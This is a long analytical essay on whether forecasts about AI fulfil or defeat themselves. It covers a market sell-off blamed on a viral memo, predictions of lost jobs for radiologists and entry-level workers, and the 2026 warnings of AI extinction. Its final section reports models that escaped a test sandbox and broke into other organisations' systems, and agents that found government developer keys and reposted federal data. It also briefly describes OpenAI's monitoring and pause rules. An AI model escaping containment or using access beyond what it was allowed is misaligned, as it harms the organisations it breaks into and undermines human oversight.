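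The study attributes the fall to Anthropic's COBOL announcement and does not consider the memo. Traders reacted to both on the same day, so daily prices cannot separate their effects. The benchmark is also a problem because it consists of seven software and computing companies, including ServiceNow and Salesforce, which both appear in the memo. If Citrini's memo pushed those shares down too, the study understates the damage to the financial companies. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns lawyers about this difficulty, since AI news about one company often moves the shares of others.

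Minute-by-minute prices would give fairly strong evidence that the memo caused the drop if DoorDash fell just as the memo reached a large new audience and a similar company it didn't mention did not. But the memo featured companies that looked vulnerable, and those might have fallen further than their competitors in any scare about AI. Even precisely timed prices also wouldn't show what the sellers believed.

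### Selling without believing the scenario

Investors could have sold without thinking the scenario was likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an investor thinks a share is worth $100 normally and $20 if the scenario comes true. At a 5 percent chance of the scenario, the share is worth $96. If the investor raises that estimate to 10 percent after reading the memo, the value drops to $92, a loss of about 4 percent. For the whole index, raising the chance of a 38 percent crash by less than three percentage points would be enough to explain a 1 percent fall.

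In the memo's scenario, the S&P 500 climbs to nearly 8,000 by October 2026, about 17 percent above its close on 23 February, before the crash begins. Someone who took the memo literally would therefore have had a reason to wait before selling, and the February sell-off was not the start of the crash it described.

The memo may have moved share prices by informing investors. It contained no new facts, but few investors may have connected AI shopping agents with card fees before, and a good argument can change how they value a share. Andy Fang, a co-founder of DoorDash, replied to Citrini that "the ground is shifting underneath our feet". If the shares had been overpriced, the memo only hastened a correction, and the threat to those businesses would have been the same without it.

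Another possible explanation is that the memo coordinated traders. An investor who thinks the memo is nonsense should still sell if enough other people are about to, and when everyone on Wall Street has read the same story over the weekend, each of them can predict when the selling will start. Vlastelica and Ford say investors in those weeks were in a "shoot first, ask questions later" mood. A fall caused by coordination should mostly reverse once the selling stops, while a fall based on information should last.

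Neither of these makes mass unemployment more likely. Merton's depositors could ruin a sound bank because they withdrew their money from it. When investors sell DoorDash shares to one another, no money leaves the company, and demand for its deliveries doesn't fall.

The scenario would start to fulfil itself only if lower share prices damaged the real economy. They could do so by shrinking people's savings, which leads them to spend less. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth roughly $60 trillion, so a 1 percent fall removed about $600 billion. By a common rule of thumb, households spend 3 to 5 cents less a year for each dollar they lose in shares. They would therefore spend $18 billion to $30 billion less, or around a tenth of 1 percent of American consumer spending. The effect would be smaller if the loss was temporary or the memo caused only part of it.

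The memo describes a more plausible route. In its story, software companies whose shares have fallen by 40 to 60 percent face boards "demanding answers", so they cut staff and buy AI. If a real company had done this in the spring of 2026 because its shares had fallen, it would have carried out step 5 of the loop. The software fund in the table had fallen about 35 percent from its September peak, but most of that drop came before the memo, and there is no public evidence that any company cut staff because of the memo.

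The memo could also have made its own forecast less likely to come true. Lenders who read about defaults on software loans might lend less to software companies, which would leave fewer loans to default. Shah used the attention to call for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses. A government that adopted such a tax would weaken the loop at step 3.

### Rebuttals and the authors' surprise

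Within two days Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a mockingly titled reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year and that the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. It also argued that new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Automating office work on the scale of the Citrini scenario, it said, would require far more computing, and the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks.

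That last argument is the most useful because it identifies a brake that the memo says does not exist, though the brake is weak if computing gets cheaper faster than demand for it grows. The job figures were a weaker reply, since the memo's crisis does not begin until 2027. Citadel Securities also argued that output cannot boom while total demand collapses, because somebody must buy the output. This is true, but in the memo spending on data centres keeps rising as consumers cut back, and by 2027 output is falling too.

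The economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he argued that Americans panicked in 1938 because the Depression and the approach of war had already frightened them, and that tariffs and talk of an attack on Iran had likewise frightened investors before the sell-off. The comparison explains investors' mood better than their behaviour, because Welles's frightened listeners mistook the play for news, whereas traders knew the Citrini scenario was hypothetical. Historians have also concluded that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic. The press may similarly have exaggerated the scenario's role in the sell-off, since a viral story makes a better headline than a tariff.

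Krugman was more certain that the economics was wrong. If AI makes goods cheaper, people who keep their jobs can buy more, and their spending should replace what the losers cut. He allowed one exception, though he said there was no evidence for it. The companies and workers who lose out could be so deep in debt that they must cut their spending by much more than the winners increase theirs. But the second half of the memo is about debt. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, and depends on whether software companies and well-paid homeowners have borrowed too much to survive a loss of income.

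Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed the memo as "science fiction" that broke basic economic principles, according to GMT8 Press' *Official denial* (2026). The administration was promoting investment in AI, so it is unlikely to have welcomed the memo.

Shah and Van Geelen said the reaction surprised them; Shah had expected a small one. Oninvest reports that Van Geelen told Bloomberg he "wouldn't have made it free" if he had known shares would move. Shah acknowledged that his firm owned shares in chip makers and was betting against companies it expected AI to disrupt. He stood to gain from a fall in those companies' shares, as Aschenbrenner did from a rise in shares he held, but this doesn't show that Shah wrote the scenario to cause a fall.

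### Prices and milestones since

Shares recovered a little on Tuesday 24 February. Latest News Todays' *AI-linked fears roil some corners of Wall Street* credits part of the rebound in software to Anthropic's announcement of new ways to connect its models to existing programs. The Defiant's *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report* found Capital One up about 4 percent that afternoon, roughly half of what it had lost, but Visa, Mastercard and American Express hardly changed. If Monday's fall had been only panic, the card companies should have recovered more, though one day is a short time to judge by. The S&P 500 finished February only 0.9 percent lower than it began, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026), while software and insurance shares fell sharply.

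The memo's claims about software were the first that anyone could test. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), published in October, cites a survey in which 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could make what they needed with coding agents. This is close to the memo's scenario, but the expected consequences had not followed. American software publishers employed about 653,000 people in August, less than 2 percent below their 2022 peak. In the memo, job postings in software fall sharply in November and December 2026, but in October postings for developers were still 16 percent higher than in January 2025.

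Other dated events in the scenario are poor tests of it. An S&P 500 near 8,000 in October 2026 would fit the memo, but it would also fit an ordinary boom. ServiceNow could miss its sales targets for reasons specific to the company. A fall in job openings below 5.5 million, which the memo also places in October, would be better evidence if it were concentrated in office jobs rather than in construction or health care. The scenario's distinctive feature is a recession in the first half of 2027, while AI is still improving and companies are still buying more of it.

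## Forecasts of lost jobs and the choices of workers and employers

The Citrini scenario imagined companies replacing office workers from 2026, but workers and employers had been hearing similar forecasts for a decade. A student who believes such a forecast may train for a different job, and an employer who believes it may stop hiring. Either decision reduces the number of people in the occupation, even if AI never learns to do the work.

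### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind the winning neural network of 2012, spoke at a machine learning conference in 2016. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff. According to Data Skeptic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, though "it might be ten years". He advised that "people should stop training radiologists now". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on the stage objected, including Yoshua Bengio.

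Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about how well software would read scans, which doesn't depend on how many students choose radiology. But the advice made sense only if hospitals would soon have more radiologists than they needed, and that does depend on how many people train.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 30,000 radiologists, and that each year 1,000 retire and 1,000 newly trained ones replace them. If the forecast deters half the recruits for five years, the country ends up 2,500 radiologists short. A new doctor needs about five more years of training to become a radiologist, so hospitals can't fill the gap quickly and raise pay to compete for existing radiologists. The forecast of a surplus would then have caused a shortage, much as Buck's wheat growers prevented a glut by expecting one.

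### Whether students stayed away

In a 2020 study by Cherry Sit and colleagues, 49 percent of 484 British medical students said AI made them less likely to consider radiology, but many of those students would never have become radiologists. Of the 281 students surveyed in *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, three-quarters would not have chosen the specialty anyway. Asked whether AI would change their choice of specialty, 9.6 percent said yes, 33.8 percent said perhaps and 56.6 percent said no. Students who wanted to be radiologists wavered more than the rest.

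*Western Australian medical students' attitudes towards artificial intelligence in healthcare* includes 48 students' explanations, in their own words, of how AI affected their interest in radiology. The most common answer, given by 22 students, was that they had no interest in radiology regardless of AI. Seven thought AI would make it a better career.

For *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2020) surveyed 476 Saudi students in April 2019. Of these, 125 ranked radiology among their top three specialties, and another 14 would have done so if they had not had to consider AI. By that measure, AI deterred about a tenth of radiology's potential recruits.

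Losing a tenth of the interested students causes a shortage only if training places then stay empty, and in the United States nearly all the places fill. American applications fell in the early 2010s, before Hinton spoke, when newly qualified radiologists had trouble finding jobs, and later recovered. In 2024 The New Republic published an essay by a doctor who was in college when Hinton gave his advice and went into radiology anyway.

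Radiologists are nevertheless scarce. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American hospitals had a record number of radiologist vacancies and that training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places. Radiologists earned about $520,000 a year on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, or roughly a tenth more after inflation. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists put the shortfall at 29 percent in 2024, although far more doctors apply for radiology training than there are places. *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, a study of Palestinian medical students from October 2026, still describes recruitment as insufficient in many countries.

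Growing demand for scans and a limited supply of training places explain the shortage of radiologists better than Hinton's forecast does. If the forecast had defeated itself, we would expect a shortage and higher pay, and both have occurred, but a drop in trainees should have caused them, and there was no such drop. Hinton's advice could have done more damage if the officials who pay for training had followed it, because cutting funding removes training places, while a place that a student turns down usually goes to somebody else.

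Both of Hinton's dates have now passed. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, and according to The Decoder he now sees AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, an interview published in June 2026, he recalled predicting that radiologists wouldn't be reading scans after about five years. That is a stronger claim than the one he made in 2016, because even if software could read a scan better than a doctor, a hospital might still want a doctor to check it, explain it to the patient and take responsibility for mistakes.

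### Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei made the much broader forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He wanted companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, and he repeated the warning in an essay in January 2026.

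Six months later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) presented this as a rebuttal of his employer. Both men could be right, because most of the five years covered by Amodei's forecast were still to come.

Amodei meant his forecast as a warning, and officials who believe it have a reason to prepare for unemployment. The forecast could defeat itself if governments respond by protecting jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, has proposed spending some of the gains from AI on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. But employers heard the warning too, and those who believe it have a reason to hire fewer graduates.

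Entry-level hiring is especially sensitive to forecasts because much of it is an investment. Harker (2026), who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, makes this point in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*. Suppose a graduate costs a company $20,000 a year more than she produces for two years, then produces $25,000 a year more than she costs for the next three (again, these figures are invented). The company gains $35,000 over the five years. But if AI takes over her job after the third year, the company loses $15,000. The company can expect to profit from hiring her only if it puts the chance of that below 70 percent. A forecast could therefore lead a company to stop hiring graduates while its AI tools still can't do their work.

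### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

A company that cuts jobs because its software already does the work would have cut them without any forecast. Job cuts help to fulfil a forecast only if the company makes them because of what it *expects* AI to do, and only if that expectation comes from the forecast. A manager who watches the software get better every few months could reach the same conclusion without having heard of Amodei.

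In May 2023, two years before Amodei's interview, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would slow or suspend hiring for back-office jobs that AI might replace. IBM had about 26,000 back-office jobs, and he thought 30 percent of them could go within five years. In early 2026, IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. Employers can easily reverse a hiring freeze based on a forecast, so the forecast could fulfil itself for only a year or two.

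Surveys differ widely on how common it is for employers to cut jobs or hiring in anticipation of AI. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who study how companies use AI, found that 90 percent of organisations had already reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of productivity gains. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that only 9 percent of the heads of large American companies surveyed by the consultancy KPMG planned to cut jobs because of AI in 2026, while 55 percent expected to hire more people because of it. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, 99 percent of chief executives expected AI to reduce their headcount at least somewhat within two years.

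The questions differed enough that one executive could truthfully give all three answers. She might have frozen hiring in accounts, be hiring engineers to install AI this year, and expect a slightly smaller company in 2028. We should be wary of quoting either the 90 percent or the 9 percent figure alone.

Companies may also cite AI when they lay people off for other reasons, a possibility raised in Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. Automation is a more flattering explanation to give investors than weak sales. If companies are using AI as an excuse, the forecast changed their explanation for the cuts but not the number of jobs lost.

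There are signs that companies are cutting jobs before AI can do the work. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, and 80 percent reported reducing their workforce. According to Angelo (2026), these reductions were unrelated to the companies' returns on AI. A researcher on a survey of finance chiefs, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the productivity gains were more hoped for than achieved. These findings are consistent with companies acting on expectations about AI, but also with companies using AI as an excuse for the cuts.

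Employers who lay people off because they expect AI to replace them soon may have to wait longer for AI that can do the work. A researcher who analysed millions of employees' reviews of their companies argues in Fortune (2026) that layoffs attributed to AI turn the remaining staff against it. Staff attitudes are one of the best predictors of whether AI makes a company more productive.

### An experiment on employers' beliefs

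All these surveys rely on executives to explain their own decisions. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, instead changed what employers believed and watched what they did. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they surveyed German tax advisers, using the official register of everyone licensed to practise. Each adviser first estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations software could do. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen majority of them how their answers compared with expert assessments, which were much higher:

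| Occupation | Share of core tasks that experts thought software could do |
|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100 percent |
| Certified tax assistant | 80 percent |
| Tax adviser | 62 percent |
| Auditor | 57 percent |

The advisers believed the experts and raised their estimates, at least for the clerks and assistants. They expected higher revenue and profits, and more of them planned to train their staff. But they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. Brüll and colleagues also matched the firms to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies the firms posted.

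Here, people read a claim about automation and believed it, and it changed some of their plans but not their hiring. This is the best evidence available on whether such claims affect hiring, and it counts against the idea that employers drop their recruitment plans when they hear an alarming number.

It may not apply to Amodei's forecast. The experts were judging what software could already do, not predicting that jobs would disappear. German tax firms had struggled for years to find enough clerks, and because regulations largely fix their fees, they profit from faster clerks by serving more clients. An employer with plenty of applicants and no extra customers might react differently. The experiment gives slight evidence of this, since firms that already used AI regularly did plan to hire fewer people, though they also planned to dismiss fewer.

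*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in summer 2026. Most expected AI not to affect their hiring over the next two years, but those who expected an effect mostly expected to hire less, especially at entry level. Rost and Stephany then asked each manager to imagine needing extra staff for a long period, and varied the kind of work at random. Managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new junior when the work required judgement and knowledge of the context.

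Two-thirds of these people used AI at least several times a week, so their expectations probably came more from what they had seen it do than from anyone's prediction. They also distinguished between kinds of work, whereas Amodei gave a single figure.

### What the employment figures can separate

Four studies from August to November 2026 looked for effects of AI on employment and hiring: *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026); a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, summarised by Irwin and Brown; the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*; and a study by Statistics Canada.

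| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month | Workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs are 19 percent below where they would be if they had kept pace with their peers in other jobs |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | American white-collar jobs compared with the trend before the pandemic | 1.5 million fewer jobs than the trend implies |
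| Banque de France | Permanent hiring and total headcount in France | Young people's hiring has fallen more in exposed jobs since late 2022, with no visible fall in headcount |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring in Canada | No broad evidence that AI has cut hiring substantially; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

None of these studies records why employers decided not to hire, so none can directly show whether they were responding to what they expected AI to do or to what it could already do. The American payroll study provides some indirect evidence because it is detailed enough to show when and where the gap appeared.

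Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. This was a relative decline of about 19 percent in the most exposed occupations (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable gap.

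The gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, about two months after Amodei's interview, so his forecast cannot have caused most of it. The gap began to open after 2022, when AI could do very little office work without supervision. Expectations, or something unrelated to AI, are therefore more likely to have caused the early part of the gap than AI taking over jobs.

The decline in exposed occupations may well have a cause unrelated to AI. These occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT appeared, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the decline continued well past the level before the boom. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and when the researchers allow for this, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. For 2022 to 2024, a large government survey shows a gap of only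 about 2 points, while the payroll data show 13.

Other details suggest that AI's actual abilities matter. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, rather than in those where they mainly use it as an aid. It also fell most in the states where people use Claude most. But employers acting on what they expect AI to do would presumably start with the same jobs, because AI looks most likely to take those.

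Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't may not settle whether AI is reducing hiring, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the reasons. If companies without AI have already stopped hiring because they plan to buy it, both groups shrink and the comparison shows no effect. The dates in company records would be better evidence. If hiring fell a year before a company installed any AI, the installed AI can't have caused the drop, but expectations or something else could have.

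The Burning Glass estimate depends heavily on its assumption that the growth of 2005 to 2019 would otherwise have continued to the present. Levanon's earlier *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 for a somewhat different group of industries and found a shortfall about twice as large. The Burning Glass report itself mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. It also found that the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent lower than usual in industries that use a lot of AI and about the same as usual elsewhere.

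In both American studies, the shortfall in workers came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI coding tools. An employer unsure about a forecast would behave this way, because it can resume hiring later, whereas dismissals are expensive and hard to undo. But an employer whose AI actually does the work might also behave this way, by not replacing people who leave. According to the programming study, some early decisions may have reflected expectations that exceeded the real gains, in which case companies may start hiring juniors again.

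### Students' choices

Students have to guess what work will be available in several years, which ought to make them attentive to forecasts. They can also see how recent graduates are doing. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI have become 5 percentage points less likely to find work at first and earn 13 percent less, partly because more of them take jobs in lower-paying industries. A student who avoids those subjects could be reacting to these figures rather than to a forecast.

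At the University of California, enrolment in computer science fell by about 3 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025, while the total number of American college students rose. The San Diego campus, which had just introduced a degree in AI, was an exception, so some students were probably moving to a related subject. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes similar choices at one university, where students felt pressure to take AI courses or go to graduate school because they saw AI research as safer from automation than ordinary programming. Some also added subjects such as biology or economics.

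In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), however, high-school students reported that generative AI had hardly influenced whether they would study computing. People are not always good at explaining their own choices, but the job market for programmers was also getting worse, so the fall in enrolment may be due more to news of unemployed graduates than to forecasts.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions and published their findings in October 2026. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the share could be higher now.

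These mathematicians had watched AI solve famous problems, so they were reacting at least partly to what it had done. But AI had not taken their jobs, so to conclude that they were less likely to stay, they had to predict how universities would respond to AI or how much they would still enjoy the work. The survey measured their expectations, not how many of them left.

If many young people left a field because they expected AI to take it over, employers would have fewer applicants and would have to raise pay to fill their remaining jobs. Higher pay would then attract students back, and those who had ignored the forecast would do well. The forecast of a collapse in demand for people would have been self-defeating, as it might have been in radiology if students had followed Hinton's advice.

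But higher pay also makes AI cheaper by comparison. If a junior programmer costs $50 an hour and AI that can do the same work costs $60, a company will hire the programmer. If a shortage raises the programmer's pay to $70, the company will use AI, and the students who stayed away will have helped cause the automation they feared. (These prices are also invented.) Which effect is stronger depends mostly on whether AI can do the job when the shortage arrives. Hospitals short of radiologists had to pay more for them because no software could do a radiologist's whole job. A company short of junior programmers can already give much of their work to coding agents.

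Pay shows little sign so far that employers or applicants have pulled back from jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious connection between young workers' starting salaries and exposure to AI. Pay should have fallen if only employers had pulled back, and risen if only applicants had. Both may have pulled back at once, or salaries may be slow to adjust. Most of the young people in the data chose what to study before ChatGPT existed, so the effect of later students' choices will take several more years to appear.

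If many students turned away from office careers, the number of people in entry-level office jobs could fall, as Amodei predicted. But unemployment could stay below the 10 to 20 percent he forecast, because people who trained as nurses or electricians would not be looking for office work.

The longer-term risk is a shortage of experienced people. A company that hires no junior programmers in 2026 saves money immediately, but it will have nobody with ten years' experience to promote in 2036, and neither will its competitors if they made the same decision. Few companies will regret it if AI can do senior work by then, but if it can't, they will have to bid against each other for the few programmers who were trained.

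## Extinction warnings and the safety measures of 2026

Amodei's forecast of lost jobs assumed that AI would do what its owners wanted. In September 2026, several researchers at his company warned that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. People who make such a forecast want it to be self-defeating. By the end of the month, OpenAI had paused its most advanced training, two members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and President Trump had signed a safety accord with six companies. But AI models had broken into other organisations' computers that summer, so governments and laboratories would have had a reason to act even if nobody had predicted extinction.

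### What the researchers predicted

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his forecast that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing other people's beliefs and gave no probability.

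Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as people intend, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade (by September 2036) at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

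Both main forecasts had conditions, which many headlines left out. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon thought AI could become extremely dangerous if developers failed to solve basic safety problems. He was fairly optimistic that American laboratories could agree to slow down together. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) also relays Coxon's more specific claim to the Wall Street Journal that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. Hubinger considered existing models a low risk, but TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* reports that he feared a superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.

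It is unclear whether Hubinger's 10 percent estimate already accounts for people's reactions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's post did not say. If he meant the risk on the present course, new safeguards would lower the real risk without making his estimate wrong. If he had already included the safeguards he expected, only a stronger response than he expected should lower his estimate.

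Hubinger's figure has weak foundations. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI, and that the public will mistake a safety researcher's guess for an expert measurement. The figure does have precedent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something as severe, and 10 percent when the question specified losing control of AI. But researchers read each other's work, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

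### What came before and after

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | The White House considers reviewing new models before release | The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model |
| June | The White House forces two Anthropic models offline | National security |
| July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask for ways to slow development | OpenAI models had escaped from a test |
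| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | The escape, and the hacking abilities of its Astra model |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger gives his estimate | Fear of superintelligence |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Fear of superintelligence |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
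| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Recent safety failures |
| 3 December | The companies agree to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December | Carrying out the Accord |

Half of these events came before Coxon's resignation. The change at the White House is the easiest to explain, because officials had heard warnings for years and rejected them. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring safety tests. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits the reversal to Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the government opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to show the government their new models early.

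Mythos seems to explain when officials changed their minds, but earlier forecasts of danger help explain why they already had an agency ready to examine those models. The agency began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration had renamed it instead of closing it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

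Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work partly because of the July letter from employees, whose signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist. But the letter followed the escape, so the incident probably led to both the letter and the pause. Forecasts also influenced the decision, though less visibly. OpenAI first published its capability thresholds in 2023, when no model could do what Astra can, because its staff expected that one eventually would.

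The September pause began 12 days after Coxon resigned, so his warning could have contributed to it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman had talked to his staff about a joint pause with rival laboratories. It links that discussion to the viral warnings and resignations as well as to the break-ins. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives a narrower reason for the pause the company actually took: a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

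The public first heard a different explanation for the pause. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after revealing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. One agent found developer keys for government data, and another copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI later said the pause was already under way by then.

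In July, an incident was enough to make OpenAI pause some of its work, when there had been no widely seen post about extinction. An incident was likely enough to cause the September pause too, though a company might have fixed the internet problem more quietly if a hundred million people had not just seen such a post.

The pauses were short, at two weeks and 11 days, and OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, between the two. Its new safeguards may matter more. By its own estimate, monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false or they are expected to stop the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, adds that developers should have to document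 the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.)

### The Accord and the bills in Congress

The Accord's wording fits the break-ins much better than the extinction warnings. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking "in unintended ways". These promises would have been a sensible response to the summer's events even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. They do not solve Hubinger's problem, that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its designers intend.

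Trump did not accept the warnings either. A few days before signing, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the one-page Accord as industry self-regulation, offered in response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far. Trump then created a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days and to prevent "overregulation" (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

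On 2 September, six days before Coxon's post, the G20 countries had endorsed American guidelines that favoured light regulation and opposed new regulators for AI (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026). The Accord four weeks later was also voluntary, so whatever changed the White House's position in September led it only to ask companies for promises, after previously asking little of them.

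In December, Trump's AI task force set deadlines for the promises. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing them. The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January.

The warnings could also have influenced Trump through voters, since elections to Congress were due on 3 November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI down. But the industry was already unpopular before Coxon resigned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 64 percent said that building data centres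 rapidly was not a good thing and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much the warnings changed public opinion.

Lichtenberg also compares Coxon's post with similar ones. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's safety culture, posted when he resigned in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril", and reached about a million people. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made people receptive, and that the post then spread through an *availability cascade*. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it because they find it plausible. The claim may be true, but its popularity isn't evidence for it. The break-ins of July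 and August had surely made people more receptive too.

Of the 2026 safety measures, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies most on forecasts. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. No incident in 2026 involved a superintelligence, so anyone who wants to ban one must be acting on a prediction. That prediction need not have been Coxon's, because Sanders was already working on legislation by 10 September and others had been making the same prediction for more than a decade.

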